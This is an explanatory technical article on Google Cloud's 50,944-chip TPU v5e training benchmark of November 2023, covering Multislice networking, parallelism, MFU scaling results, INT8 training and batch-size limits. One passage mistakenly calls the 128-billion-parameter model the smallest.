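# Google Cloud's 50,944-chip TPU v5e training run of November 2023

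## What Google announced and how the job was built

On 8 November 2023 Google Cloud, the division of Google that rents computing power to other organizations, reported that it had run a training job for large language models on 50,944 of its own AI chips. A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts text. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the long calculation that sets them. The TPU v5e (tensor processing unit) chips were arranged in 199 groups of 256, which Google calls pods. *Google Cloud demonstrates the world’s largest distributed training job* (Anantharaman, 2023) gives the cluster's peak speed as 10 exa-FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic or 20 exa-OP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. One exa-FLOP/s is a billion billion floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part) per second, while exa-OP/s here counts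 operations on whole numbers. Both figures are upper limits, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the maximum speed of one chip.

Anantharaman, a product management lead at Google Cloud, described the run as "what we believe to be" the largest publicly disclosed LLM training job in the world, "in terms of the number of chips used for training". This is narrower than the headline's claim that Google had demonstrated the world's largest such job. A rival could have run a larger job without disclosing it. Ranking jobs by chip count also favors clusters of many modest chips over those with fewer, faster ones.

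The "job" was a series of benchmarks. For each of four model sizes, Google launched jobs on anything from one pod to 160, and it then ran further jobs on all 199. Anantharaman reports how fast these jobs ran and how long they took to start, but names no finished model from them. The post is the only first-hand account of the run, and it is also a product launch. It announced that Multislice, the software that joined the pods, was generally available to paying customers after a preview that began in August. Google did publish the code, however, and the MaxText repository points to run settings for all four model sizes.

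### Why one job needs so many chips

One reason to spread training over many chips is that a single chip would take too long. Anantharaman uses the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or a piece of one). Training a 32-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens, a round number chosen for illustration, would therefore take about 1.9 × 10^23 operations. At 16-bit peak speed, that would take a single TPU v5e 31 years and the full cluster a little over five hours, though no real job runs at peak.

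The other reason is memory. Training stores the parameters and typically two running averages for each one, which the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, keeps. Anantharaman counts three four-byte numbers per parameter, so a model with 128 billion parameters takes up 1.536 terabytes. Google Cloud's *TPU v5e*, the chip's specification page, lists 16 gigabytes of memory per chip, so it would take 96 chips just to hold that model.

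The same page lists a peak of 197 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 393 trillion in INT8. BF16 is a 16-bit floating-point number format. Like scientific notation with very few digits, it covers a huge range of values at low precision. INT8 is an eight-bit format that can represent only 256 evenly spaced whole numbers, so software must rescale values to fit that range and round them, but the chip multiplies INT8 numbers twice as fast. Google ran the full cluster in both formats, using a library called AQT for the INT8 jobs.

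### Pods, slices and two very different networks

Inside a pod, the chips form a 16-by-16 grid. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online TPU training guide *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that each chip links directly to its four nearest neighbors, and that links at the edges wrap around to the opposite side, which halves the longest route. Google calls these links the inter-chip interconnect, or ICI. A slice is a set of chips within one pod that are connected by ICI. Customers can rent slices much smaller than a pod, but in this run every slice was a whole pod.

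A TPU v5e pod holds at most 256 chips, so Google needed 199 pods for the job. TPU v4 pods hold up to 4,096 chips, so 13 of them could in principle have supplied the same number. The v5e cost less than half as much as the v4, according to Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2023) in *Expanding our AI-optimized infrastructure portfolio*, but using it made the networking problem harder.

Data moving between pods takes a slower route, from the chip to its host (an ordinary server with a CPU), across the general data center network (DCN) to another host, and then to the receiving chip. Anantharaman gives total capacities of 73,400 terabits per second (Tb/s) within pods, 1,270 between pods, and 1 between the whole cluster and Google's storage service. The figure for traffic between pods matches the specification page, which lists 6.4 Tb/s per pod. The figure for the ICI, within pods, is about a tenth lower than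 the page implies, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. Per chip, the ICI carries roughly 1,440 gigabits per second and the DCN 25, a ratio of about 58 to one.

Before Multislice, a Google Cloud customer's training run could use only one slice, according to a Google post quoted in Data Center Frontier's *Google Unveils TPU/GPU Enhancements for Large-Scale Data Center AI Workloads*. The largest slice on offer had 3,072 TPU v4 chips. The November cluster had nearly 17 times as many chips and, because each v5e is slower than a v4, about 12 times the peak speed. The limit applied to customers more than to Google itself. Vahdat and Lohmeyer wrote that Google had already used Multislice technology to create PaLM, its own family of language models.

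### One training step

Because of the 58-fold gap, anything that chips must exchange constantly has to stay inside a pod, and only what they can exchange once per step should travel between pods. Google therefore gave each pod a complete copy of the model and a different share of the training text, an arrangement known as data parallelism. Within each pod, it divided the copy among the 256 chips using fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), in which each chip permanently stores only its own fraction, or shard, of the model.

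How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* sets out the sequence of operations for each method. Put together for this job, a single step goes as follows:

1. Every chip receives its own batch of text.
2. In the forward pass, the chips work through the model one layer at a time. For each layer, a chip collects the missing shards from the rest of its pod over the ICI, does its multiplications, and discards the borrowed shards. It can fetch the next layer's shards while it is still calculating.
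3. The chips compare the model's predictions with the real text and work backward through the layers, collecting the shards again. This yields the gradients, which indicate how to change each parameter to reduce the error. The chips add up their gradients across the pod, and each keeps only the totals for its own shard.
4. Each chip's gradients go out over the DCN, and the pods average them.
5. Each chip updates its own shard. Since all pods apply the same average, their copies of the model remain identical, and the next step can begin.

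Steps 2 and 3 move too much data to run between pods. In 16-bit form, the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes, and every chip has to receive nearly all of them twice per step. Each transfer takes about a third of a second over the ICI, but would take about 20 seconds if every chip had to fetch the weights through its own share of the DCN. The averaging in step 4 puts much less load on the DCN. Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU Multislice Overview* puts the traffic at up to 64 bits per parameter per step, which also takes about a third of a second for the same model over one pod's connection. The averaging can also overlap with the backward pass, because no later calculation in that pass has to wait for it.

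For the largest model, Google combined FSDP with tensor parallelism, in which several chips split each parameter matrix and process the same text together. The chips must exchange intermediate results before and after each block of the model, and the calculation stops until those results arrive. Google Cloud advises against ever using tensor parallelism between slices.

The table uses Anantharaman's figure of 12 bytes per parameter for each of the four models. The rest of each chip's memory has to hold gradients, shards copied from other chips, and intermediate results.

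| Parameters | Stored state per copy | Share per chip (of 16 GB) | Division within the pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 billion | 192 GB | 0.75 GB | FSDP |
| 32 billion | 384 GB | 1.5 GB | FSDP |
| 64 billion | 768 GB | 3 GB | FSDP |
| 128 billion | 1,536 GB | 6 GB | FSDP and tensor parallelism |

In this layout, every pod must hold a full copy of the model, so adding pods speeds up training but doesn't make room for a larger model. One pod has about 4.1 terabytes of memory, which at 12 bytes per parameter rules out models much above 340 billion parameters.

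The second concerns the batch, the amount of text the whole cluster processes before each update. Averaging between pods adds no time only if the backward pass lasts longer than the exchange, which requires enough text per pod. With the v5e's figures, Google Cloud's formula gives a minimum of about 126,000 tokens per pod, or 25 million across 199 pods. The actual batches were probably far larger. Anantharaman gives a sequence length of 2,048 tokens for the 32-billion-parameter model, and if each chip handled even one such sequence, a step on the full cluster would use 104 million tokens. How To Scale Your Model cites a batch of about 40 million for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model of 2024, and warns that larger batches bring diminishing returns because the gradients are already almost free of noise. This would matter to a team trying to train a good model, though it doesn't affect a speed benchmark.

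### The software, and what broke at this size

Google built the job mainly with four pieces of software. MaxText, an open-source language model written in Python with Google's JAX library, supplied the models. XLA, a compiler, turned that code into instructions for the chips and generated the communication between them, so developers did not have to write code for traffic between pods. Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's service for managing large groups of machines, controlled the computers the chips were attached to. XPK, a tool that runs on GKE, created the clusters, submitted the jobs and showed their status.

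Google divided each pod into 64 virtual machines with four chips apiece, for a total of 12,736. This was close to GKE's limit at the time of 15,000 machines, or nodes, per cluster, which Google later raised to 65,000, according to Techzine's *GKE goes big*. Anantharaman writes that engineers had to rework how GKE assigned internal network addresses, looked up machine names and scheduled work. Each virtual machine also exchanged data with its counterparts in all the other pods, and at first the transfers between chips and hosts grew in proportion to the number of pods, which slowed the job down. Changes to XLA's runtime, the part that operates during the job, removed that bottleneck.

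The connection to storage had the least bandwidth. Reading the training text began to slow jobs at 64 pods, so Google had only some of the hosts read it. Loading checkpoints, the saved copies of the model's state that jobs restart from after a failure, was a bigger problem. By default every pod loaded its own copy. For the 128-billion-parameter model, that took 40 minutes, because about 300 terabytes had to move over a 1 Tb/s connection. Google changed the software so that one pod reads the checkpoint and sends it to the others over the DCN. Anantharaman calculates that this should take about 16 seconds "in principle", but reports no measured time.

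## Google's measurements of speed and scaling

Google judged its benchmark jobs mainly by model FLOPs utilization (MFU), which is the useful arithmetic a chip does per second as a share of its 16-bit peak. To find the useful arithmetic, Anantharaman counts the operations a model needs for each token of text:

operations per token = 6N + 12LHQT

N is the number of parameters. Each one is used in one multiplication and one addition on the forward pass and in twice as many operations on the backward pass, for a total of six. The second term covers attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the others in its sequence. L is the number of layers, H is the number of attention heads (units that make these comparisons in parallel within a layer), Q is the size of each head, and T is the length of the sequence. Multiplying the total by the number of tokens a chip handles in one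 step, then dividing by the step's duration, gives the chip's observed speed. Dividing that speed by the v5e's peak of 197 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) gives the MFU.

At these model sizes, the first term is much larger than the attention term. H times Q equals the model's width, the number of values that represent each token, according to *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023). In a standard design, N is roughly 12L times the square of the width, so the ratio of the first term to the attention term is about six times the width divided by T. With sequences of 2,048 tokens and a width of 8,192, a plausible figure for a model of about 32 billion parameters, attention adds about 4% to the first term.

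Google's best result came from the 32-billion-parameter model on a single pod, where each chip ran at about 132 TFLOP/s, or 66.86% of its 197 TFLOP/s peak. Excluding attention, training takes 192 billion operations per token, so each chip processed nearly 690 tokens per second and the pod about 176,000. At that rate, training on a trillion tokens would take 66 days.

To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results and recalculate them during the backward pass. MFU excludes this repeated work, so it translates directly into training speed, as Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* explains. The MFU formula slightly overcounts attention, because it includes comparisons between all pairs of tokens when a model that predicts text needs to compare each token only with earlier ones. MaxText's developers have since halved the attention count, according to a note in MaxText's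 *Optimized models tiering*. If attention adds 4%, this change would lower the 66.86% figure by a little over one percentage point.

### Results from one pod to 32

The MaxText repository gives exact 16-bit results for the part of Google's sweep that ran on 1 to 32 pods. The last row of the table shows the scaling efficiency, which is the MFU at 32 pods divided by the MFU at one pod. This is the share of its single-pod speed that each chip kept at 32 pods.

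| Pods | Chips | 16 billion | 32 billion | 64 billion | 128 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 61.10% | 66.86% | 59.90% | 56.06% |
| 2 | 512 | 59.37% | 64.81% | 56.66% | 55.82% |
| 4 | 1,024 | 59.14% | 64.10% | 55.85% | 54.93% |
| 8 | 2,048 | 58.27% | 63.67% | 54.96% | 52.93% |
| 16 | 4,096 | 56.56% | 62.26% | 53.29% | 50.86% |
| 32 | 8,192 | 54.65% | 60.40% | 50.18% | 46.25% |
| Scaling efficiency | | 89.4% | 90.3% | 83.8% | 82.5% |

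With 32 times as many chips, the 32-billion-parameter model trained about 29 times as fast, which would cut a 66-day training run to 2.3 days. The 128-billion-parameter model trained about 26 times as fast.

These are high figures for 2023. Google had earlier reported an MFU of 21% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and 46% for its own PaLM, which it trained on 6,144 TPU v4 chips. Those figures came from real training runs, whereas the v5e jobs were benchmarks. MFU is also relative to each chip's own peak. A v4 chip peaks at 275 TFLOP/s, so PaLM's 46% is about 127 TFLOP/s per chip, slightly more than the 119 that each v5e chip reached in the 32-pod job.

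The two larger models probably lost more because of memory. The largest model's stored state takes up 6 of the 16 gigabytes on each chip, against 0.75 for the smallest, and its intermediate results are also bigger. That leaves room for fewer tokens per chip, so there is less arithmetic to do while the pods exchange gradients. Size alone shouldn't matter much, because a model with twice as many parameters has twice as many gradients to send but also needs about twice as much arithmetic per token, which gives the chips twice as long to send them. The largest model's tensor parallelism also forces chips within a pod to wait for one another, but this happens even with only one pod, so it does more to explain the model's 56% starting point than its faster decline.

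The DCN's capacity doesn't account for all of the loss either. MaxText's example command for the 16-billion-parameter model gives each chip four sequences. If each has 2,048 tokens, a step takes about 6.6 seconds on one pod at the measured speed, and about 0.8 seconds longer on 32 pods. Sending the gradients over a pod's 6.4 Tb/s connection should take only 0.16 seconds, nearly all of it hidden behind the backward pass. The benchmark may have used a different batch, but a larger one would widen the gap between the extra time and the transfer time. Some of the extra time is probably spent copying data through the host computers, and some waiting, since no pod can finish a step until the slowest one has sent its gradients. Google Cloud also warns that the DCN can briefly drop packets, and advises customers to use about twice the minimum batch per pod that its formula gives.

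The losses grew as pods were added. The largest model lost 4% of its speed per chip going from 8 pods to 16, and another 9% going from 16 to 32. The 32-billion-parameter model lost 2% and 3% over the same two doublings.

The table stops at 32 pods, which is only 16% of the chips in the full cluster. Google published the results for larger jobs as charts, and the text of Anantharaman's post gives no MFU for them. The post's one exact speed for the whole cluster, 5.32 exa-OP/s, comes from an 8-bit run, so it can't be used to extend the table. As a rough projection, if every later doubling reduced MFU as much as the step from 16 pods to 32, MFU on 199 pods would be about 56% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 36% for the largest. The true values could be lower, because MFU was falling by more with each doubling, or higher if Google's engineers removed some of the causes.

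### Strong and weak scaling

Anantharaman describes the sweep as having "strong scaling outcomes" up to 160 pods. In high-performance computing, "strong scaling" means that the total work stays fixed while the number of chips grows, so the job should finish sooner. In weak scaling, the work grows with the number of chips, and the goal is for each chip to keep its speed. For a given model, the work in one training step is the batch, so strong scaling would mean dividing the same batch among more pods.

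The published settings suggest that Google measured weak scaling. *High Performance Model Configs*, the guide to MaxText's benchmark scripts, describes scripts that each set a batch size, while the user chooses the number of pods in the launch command. Each of the four models has one v5e script, and MaxText's batch setting is per chip, so running the same script on 32 pods instead of one multiplies the total batch by 32. This inference assumes that Google didn't change the batch setting between jobs.

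Weak scaling is much easier than strong scaling because each pod has to send about the same quantity of gradients however much text it has processed. In weak scaling, the batch grows with the number of pods, so the backward pass takes as long as before and can still overlap with the gradient exchange. In strong scaling, the batch is fixed, so adding pods shortens the backward pass without shortening the exchange.

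In the 16-billion-parameter example, this would quickly become a problem. One pod with four sequences per chip processes about 2.1 million tokens per step. Dividing that batch among 32 pods would leave each with about 65,500 tokens, roughly half the 126,000 that Google Cloud's formula requires on v5e. At peak speed, the backward pass would take 0.08 seconds, but the exchange would take 0.16. There would also be only 1,024 sequences for 8,192 chips, so engineers would have to split single sequences or parts of the model among several chips. On 199 pods, each pod's share would be about a twelfth of the minimum. In 2020, Kumar, Bradbury and colleagues at Google reported in *Exploring the Limits of Concurrency in ML Training on Google TPUs* that they had used model parallelism, which divides the model as well as the data, to get past the limits of a fixed batch on 4,096 TPU v3 chips.

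Anantharaman may have meant only that the results were good. Google's publications also use the terms loosely. How To Scale Your Model defines strong scaling as any proportional rise in throughput as chips are added, and Google Cloud's Multislice guide uses the phrase for hiding the exchange behind the backward pass. In the same guide, Google Cloud tells customers to double their batch if they want twice the speed from a second slice, which is weak scaling in the usual sense. By November 2024, Google Cloud was using the standard label, reporting 99% efficiency on 12 pods of Trillium, a later TPU, in a "weak scaling comparison". The baseline was four pods, so the figure excludes any speed the chips lose in going from one pod to four.

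Google showed that 32 pods can process text about 29 times as fast as one, an efficiency of 90%. A customer using 32 pods would finish training a model 29 times sooner only if the model learned as much from each token in a batch 32 times larger, and a speed benchmark doesn't test that.

### Storage, hosts and start-up

The MaxText table stops just short of 64 pods, where reading the training text began to slow jobs. At 64 pods, 4,096 virtual machines were making separate requests for data, and that number is a likelier cause of the slowdown than the volume of text. Google's remedy reduced the number of machines making requests. The volume was probably not the problem, because even on the full cluster, four sequences per chip would come to 417 million tokens per step. At four bytes per token, that is 1.7 gigabytes, which the 1 Tb/s connection to storage could carry in 13 milliseconds.

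Transfers between chips and hosts grew with every added pod, a problem Google fixed by changing the XLA runtime. The amount of gradient data each pod must exchange, by contrast, levels off once there are more than two pods. Engineers also reworked GKE and stored copies of the job's software image on the machines in advance, so that thousands of machines wouldn't have to download it when a job began.

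The wait for the largest model's checkpoint was 40 minutes because 199 copies, one for each pod, had to cross the 1 Tb/s connection to storage. Each copy is 1.536 terabytes and takes about 12 seconds to transfer. A 32-pod job would have waited between six and seven minutes.

In the revised method, one pod reads the checkpoint in 12 seconds and broadcasts it to the others. For the broadcast, Anantharaman counts the data twice, presumably because the exchange takes two passes, for a total of 24.6 terabits. A pod's 64 virtual machines can together move 6.4 terabits per second, so the broadcast takes about 4 seconds. The total is 16 seconds, 150 times faster than before. This estimate assumes that both networks run at their full rated speed, which they rarely do, but even a result several times worse would be a large improvement. The estimated time barely changes with the number of pods. For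 saving, Google likewise had a single pod write the checkpoint, which greatly reduces the number of requests to the storage service.

Start-up as a whole did not improve in this way. Anantharaman reports that the time to start a job "scaled near-linearly with the number of chips", but gives the times only in a chart. This scaling is a weakness because adding chips, which is meant to shorten training, also lengthens the wait before training begins and leaves more chips idle during it. If start-up time doubles when the cluster doubles, idle chip-hours quadruple. MFU excludes this idle time because it covers only the time spent on training steps.

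In a run lasting weeks, restarts matter more than a single slow start, which would add little to the total time. When a slice fails, Multislice replaces it and resets all the others, so one fault stops the whole job. Doubling the number of machines about doubles the expected number of faults, and if each restart also takes twice as long, the share of time lost to restarts quadruples. Restarts can also slow the steps that follow them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much later run on Nvidia chips in which the warm-up after restarts cut average MFU from 21% to 18%, reducing training speed by about a seventh.

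Anantharaman calls the start times "impressive" but accepts that they could be better. Engineers were working on making GKE schedule work faster and on compiling the program before the job starts, so that 50,944 chips don't have to wait for the compiler. MaxText now includes a tool that compiles the program for a large TPU cluster on a single ordinary computer and saves it, so the cluster can load it at every start or restart. Engineers can also use the tool to check in advance whether the job will run out of memory. Compiling in advance should remove most of the compilation delay, but machines still have to be scheduled and connected, and Anantharaman doesn't break down the start-up time to show which part grew with the number of chips.

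## Training in 8-bit numbers, and whether a usable model would result

Google reported an 8-bit speed of 5.32 exa-OP/s for the full cluster, which is useful only if the job could have produced a good model. That depends on how much harm 8-bit rounding does and whether a batch spread over 50,944 chips leaves the model enough updates to learn from.

### How INT8 training works

Training consists largely of multiplying matrices of activations (the intermediate values that represent the text) by matrices of weights, which make up nearly all of a model's parameters. AQT converts both to small whole numbers just before each multiplication. Google's *AQT*, the library's documentation, gives the simplest version:

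1. For each row of activations, the chip finds the largest absolute value and calculates the scale that would turn it into 127. It does the same for each column of weights.
2. It multiplies every number by its scale and rounds to the nearest whole number.
3. It multiplies the two matrices in INT8. It adds up the products as 32-bit integers, because a single product can be as large as 16,129.
4. It divides each total by the row's scale and the column's scale, which converts the answer back to ordinary units.

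Suppose a row contains 1.27 and −0.304, and a column contains 0.127 and 0.0456. The scales are 100 and 1,000, so after rounding, the row becomes 127 and −30, and the column becomes 127 and 46. The products add up to 14,749. Dividing by 100,000 gives 0.14749, and the exact answer is 0.14743.

Rounding loses more precision when one value is far larger than its neighbors. If the same row also contained the number 100, the row's scale would drop to 1.27 and −0.304 would round to zero. Because every row and column has its own scale, an outlier reduces precision only in its own row or column.

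Each multiplication in the forward pass leads to two in the backward pass, one for the gradients of the activations and one for the gradients of the weights. AQT can quantize all three, and the documentation's main example does so for the layers that multiply activations by weights. Google's blog post on the library, republished by AIPressRoom as *Accurate Quantized Training (AQT) for TPU v5e*, contrasts this with two older methods. Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model. Quantization-aware training rounds only during the forward pass, so the model learns to tolerate rounding but training gets no faster.

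The weights stay in floating point, and AQT makes a fresh INT8 copy for each multiplication. Neighboring INT8 values differ by nearly 0.8% of the column's largest weight, and a single update usually changes a weight by much less. A weight stored only in INT8 would keep rounding back to its old value, but the floating-point weight accumulates small changes until they are large enough to alter the INT8 value. Rounding also has no useful gradient, since a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the rounded value the same. According to MaxText's *Quantization*, the software handles this with a "straight-through estimator", which ignores the rounding when it calculates gradients.

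INT8 training speeds up the arithmetic, but it does not reduce the 12 bytes of state stored per parameter or the amount of gradient data that pods send each other.

### The gain in speed and the loss in quality

According to Anantharaman, AQT gave 1.2 to 1.4 times as many steps per second as of October 2023. The gain is smaller than the chip's twofold advantage in INT8 multiplication because much of a training step is spent on other work, including the rounding and scaling themselves. Google's AQT post reports that step time fell from 9,054 to 7,268 milliseconds for the 16-billion-parameter MaxText model, and from 11,798 to 8,431 milliseconds for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Doubling the speed of about 40% of the first model's step and 57% of the second's would produce these savings.

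In an outside test described in *620 Int8 Training*, Wang added AQT to the software of Marin, an open project that builds language models, and tried it on a v5e pod.

| Parameters | INT8 speed relative to 16-bit baseline | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 1.05 | Wang |
| 8 billion | 1.17 | Wang |
| 16 billion | 1.25 | Google |
| 175 billion | 1.40 | Google |

The gain grows with model size, probably because larger matrices involve more multiplication for each number the chip has to round. The comparison isn't exact, since the software differed and Google's 175-billion-parameter run had an extra optimization. Speed also depended on the settings. With AQT's default configuration, Wang's smallest model ran much slower in INT8 than in the baseline, at 40% MFU against 57%.

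Anantharaman claims only that the quality gap is smaller than the one "normally associated with quantizing a model trained in BF16 to INT8". This is a weak claim, because post-training quantization often does noticeable harm. The AQT post reports a stricter comparison, between INT8 and BF16 training. Engineers gave two 16-billion-parameter models the same starting values and the same data, so that only the number format differed. After "a long training", in the post's words, the INT8 model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, was higher by 0.00133, or less than 0.1%. In the standard units for loss, that means the model gave the correct next token a probability about 0.13% lower on average, a smaller difference than changing the random starting values would have made.

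Wang's losses also matched the baseline to within 1% at both sizes, though 1% is a much looser standard than Google's result. Together these tests are good evidence that INT8 rounding does little harm in models of up to 16 billion parameters, but three of the four models in the November benchmark were larger.

### What 5.32 exa-OP/s implies

For INT8 jobs, Google replaced MFU with effective model FLOPs utilization (EMFU). EMFU counts useful 8-bit and 16-bit operations together but still divides by the chip's 16-bit peak of 197 trillion operations per second. A chip working entirely in INT8 could therefore score almost 200%.

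A total of 5.32 exa-OP/s across 50,944 chips is about 104 trillion operations per second per chip. That rate is an EMFU of 53%, but only 27% of the chip's 8-bit peak.

Anantharaman doesn't specify which model reached this speed, and the estimate of how well the job scaled depends on which it was. In the table below, the second column shows how fast the cluster would have run in BF16 if every chip had kept its single-pod speed. The last column estimates scaling efficiency in INT8, assuming that a single pod would have run 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast in INT8 as in BF16, the speedup Google reports. All the figures are calculated from Google's published numbers.

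| Parameters | BF16 speed with perfect scaling (exa-FLOP/s) | 5.32 as a share of that | Implied INT8 scaling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 billion | 6.13 | 87% | 62–72% |
| 32 billion | 6.71 | 79% | 57–66% |
| 64 billion | 6.01 | 88% | 63–74% |
| 128 billion | 5.63 | 95% | 68–79% |

Whichever model it was, the 8-bit job on 199 pods ran slower than 199 separate pods would have run in 16-bit. The job lost between a fifth and two-fifths of its potential INT8 speed to scaling. The losses were smaller in the 16-bit runs on up to 32 pods, where efficiency was between 82% and 90%, but the 8-bit job used six times as many pods.

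The projected 16-bit MFU on 199 pods can help identify which model produced the observed 53% EMFU. Adding the INT8 gain to those projections would give an EMFU of roughly 67% to 78% for the 32-billion-parameter model, 51% to 60% for the 64-billion-parameter model and 43% to 50% for the largest. The observed figure fits the two larger models best. If it came from the 32-billion-parameter model, scaling must have become much worse beyond 32 pods.

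INT8 probably makes scaling harder because, as in strong scaling, the backward pass gets shorter but the gradient exchange does not. Wang's gain from INT8 fell from 17.4% on one pod to 14.7% on two. Liang and Mehta describe the same problem on a later TPU in *Inside the optimization of FP8 training on Ironwood*, where faster multiplication exposed delays that slower arithmetic had hidden.

### The batch-size problem

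The main objection to calling the November job "training" is the amount of text in each step. Google's step time for the 16-billion-parameter model, 9,054 milliseconds, gives a rough idea of the batch size. At the single-pod speed in MaxText's results, a chip could process between five and six sequences of 2,048 tokens in that time. With six sequences per chip, the 50,944 chips would process 626 million tokens before each update, about 150 times the roughly 4 million usual for large models at the time.

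A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. NVIDIA cites research suggesting that GPT-3 would best be trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, or 21 per parameter. For a 16-billion-parameter model, the rule gives 320 billion tokens, which the cluster would process in about 510 steps. At 5.32 exa-OP/s, those steps would take just over an hour and a half.

A model trained this way would probably be poor. Large batches have diminishing returns, and each update can change the model only a limited amount before training becomes unstable, so the model needs many updates. With a batch of 4 million tokens, the same 320 billion tokens would allow 80,000 updates. Anantharaman's post reports no loss for any full-cluster job, so it offers no evidence that the model was learning at a reasonable rate.

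The objection is strongest for the smallest model, which has 128 billion parameters. Training it on twenty tokens per parameter would take 2.56 trillion tokens. With one sequence per chip, or 104 million tokens per step, that is about 24,500 steps. Each pod would still process four times the minimum amount of text that Google Cloud's formula requires to overlap the gradient exchange with computation. At 5.32 exa-OP/s, the run would last a little over four days, though chips with less text per step might not sustain that speed. Tensor parallelism could reduce the batch further by having several chips share a sequence.

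Developers can also train on much more than 20 tokens per parameter. According to sam.onl (2026), the two-billion-parameter model AuroraGPT-2B used batches of 50 million tokens and about 7.77 trillion training tokens in total. If the batch size stayed the same throughout, that allowed about 155,000 updates. The same number of updates with batches of 626 million tokens would require 97 trillion tokens.

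A cluster of this size could plausibly train a large model on a lot of text, but with different settings from those of the 16-billion-parameter benchmark. Google measured throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, and larger batches tend to improve throughput even when the model learns less from each token.

### Runs that had to reach a result

MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, measures how long it takes to train a model to a set quality, so a submitter gains nothing by processing text that doesn't improve the model. MLCommons (2023), the consortium that runs it, published a new round of results in the same month as Google's announcement, with eleven entries that trained GPT-3.

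Google's entry used 4,096 TPU v5e chips in 16 pods joined by Multislice, according to VentureBeat (2023). That is 8% as many chips as the larger job used. The GPT-3 step times in Google's AQT post come from its work on this benchmark. Even at peak speed, 4,096 chips could process only about 9 million tokens in 11.8 seconds, the length of a 16-bit step. So if the step times are for all 4,096 chips, the batch was at least 70 times smaller than 626 million tokens.

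NVIDIA had the largest entry, with 10,752 H100 chips, and finished in 3.92 minutes. It had tripled its chip count since the previous round, which made its result 2.8 times faster. This speedup is a more demanding measure than Google's scaling figures because it reflects any learning lost to a larger batch as well as time lost to communication.

The test is short, however. technology24foryou's *Google, Intel, Nvidia Battle in Generative AI Training* (2023) explains that systems train GPT-3 only up to a checkpoint indicating that a full run would reach the required accuracy. NVIDIA estimates that a full run on 3.7 trillion tokens would take eight days at the same speed, which implies that the benchmark covers about 1.3 billion tokens. The 16-billion-parameter job on Google's full cluster would have processed that many tokens in two steps. Google's entry is good evidence that INT8 training works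 in a model of 175 billion parameters, but it can't rule out problems later in a long run.

NVIDIA ran into the batch limit in a companion benchmark for scientific computing, which involved training OpenFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Larger batches made the model less accurate, so engineers had to divide the work on each protein among several chips. Using four times as many chips in the first phase made training only 1.7 times faster, and using eight times as many brought no further gain.

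Several finished models also show that training across slices works, though on far fewer than 50,944 chips. Google trained Gemma 7B, an open model, on 4,096 v5e chips, and Apple trained its 2025 server model on 8,192 of the faster TPU v5p chips, in four slices. Google's Bard chatbot team used v5e for training runs on "thousands of chips", according to a Google post republished as AIPressRoom's *Cloud TPU v5e is generally available*. The Marin project later trained a 32-billion-parameter model partly on v5p slices coordinated with Multislice, and Google places that model in the top group of open models.

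### 8-bit training since 2023

Most 8-bit training now uses FP8, a floating-point format. Unlike INT8 values, FP8 values are close together near zero and further apart as they get larger, so they cover a much wider range. This suits gradients, which vary widely in size. NVIDIA and Intel already used FP8 in the November 2023 MLPerf round. VentureBeat reported that Google did too, but Google wrote in its post that it used INT8, and the v5e had no FP8 hardware.

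The first TPU with FP8 hardware was Ironwood. Liang and Mehta, who work at Google, describe an FP8 method for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, that processed 3,307 tokens per second per chip on 256 chips, compared with 2,590 in BF16. The speedup of about 1.3 times is in the middle of the range that Google reported for INT8 in 2023. As with INT8, the gain was limited because large parts of each step don't benefit from faster multiplication. They used a more precise FP8 variant for weights and activations, and one with a wider range for gradients. They left the core attention calculation in higher precision because quantizing it clearly reduced quality and saved almost no time.

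Google is also retiring AQT in favor of a newer library, Qwix, which supports INT8 and FP8. Liang and Mehta call the integer formats "legacy".

The number of values that share a scale is still a compromise. When DeepSeek first trained the model, it used a separate scale for every block of 128 values, which limits the effect of outliers more than one scale per row does. But Ironwood's multiplication unit works on 256 values at a time, so blocks of 128 leave much of it idle. The engineers recommend blocks of at least 512. The next training chip, TPU 8t, is due to handle small blocks in hardware.

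Long runs remain the hardest test of 8-bit training. According to the MaxText documentation, Google's engineers trained from an existing checkpoint for 300 steps, or about 2.5 billion tokens, to validate the DeepSeek-V3 method. In the discussion below Liang and Mehta's post, a user reported sudden jumps in loss during FP8 training that did not occur in BF16. Recalculating the scales during training removed the jumps for at least 12,000 steps. When the user switched to blocks of 512 values with fixed scales, the jumps returned after more than 10,000 steps.

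## What the run tells outsiders about Google's computing power

Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it owns, so a disclosed training run on 50,944 of them is rare evidence about its hardware. Outsiders need a common unit to compare the cluster with rival machines or with Google's total stock, because a v5e is much slower than the chips most other large AI developers were buying in 2023.

### Converting TPUs into H100s

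The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's leading AI chip of the time. The calculation multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each, then divides by the peak speed of one H100. In 16-bit arithmetic:

50,944 × 197 TFLOP/s ÷ 989 TFLOP/s ≈ 10,150 H100-equivalents

Each v5e therefore counts as a fifth of an H100.

Ordinary training uses dense matrices, so the comparison should use the H100's dense speed. Nvidia also advertises a 16-bit speed of 1,979 TFLOP/s, but the chip reaches it only with sparse matrices, in which two of every four numbers are zero and the hardware skips them. Dividing by the sparse figure is a common mistake that halves the answer, to about 5,070 H100s. It is easy to make because 1,979 is also the H100's dense peak in 8-bit arithmetic. That makes it the right divisor when the comparison uses the v5e's 8-bit peak of 393 trillion operations per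 second. The 8-bit comparison gives about 10,120 H100s, almost the same as the 16-bit one.

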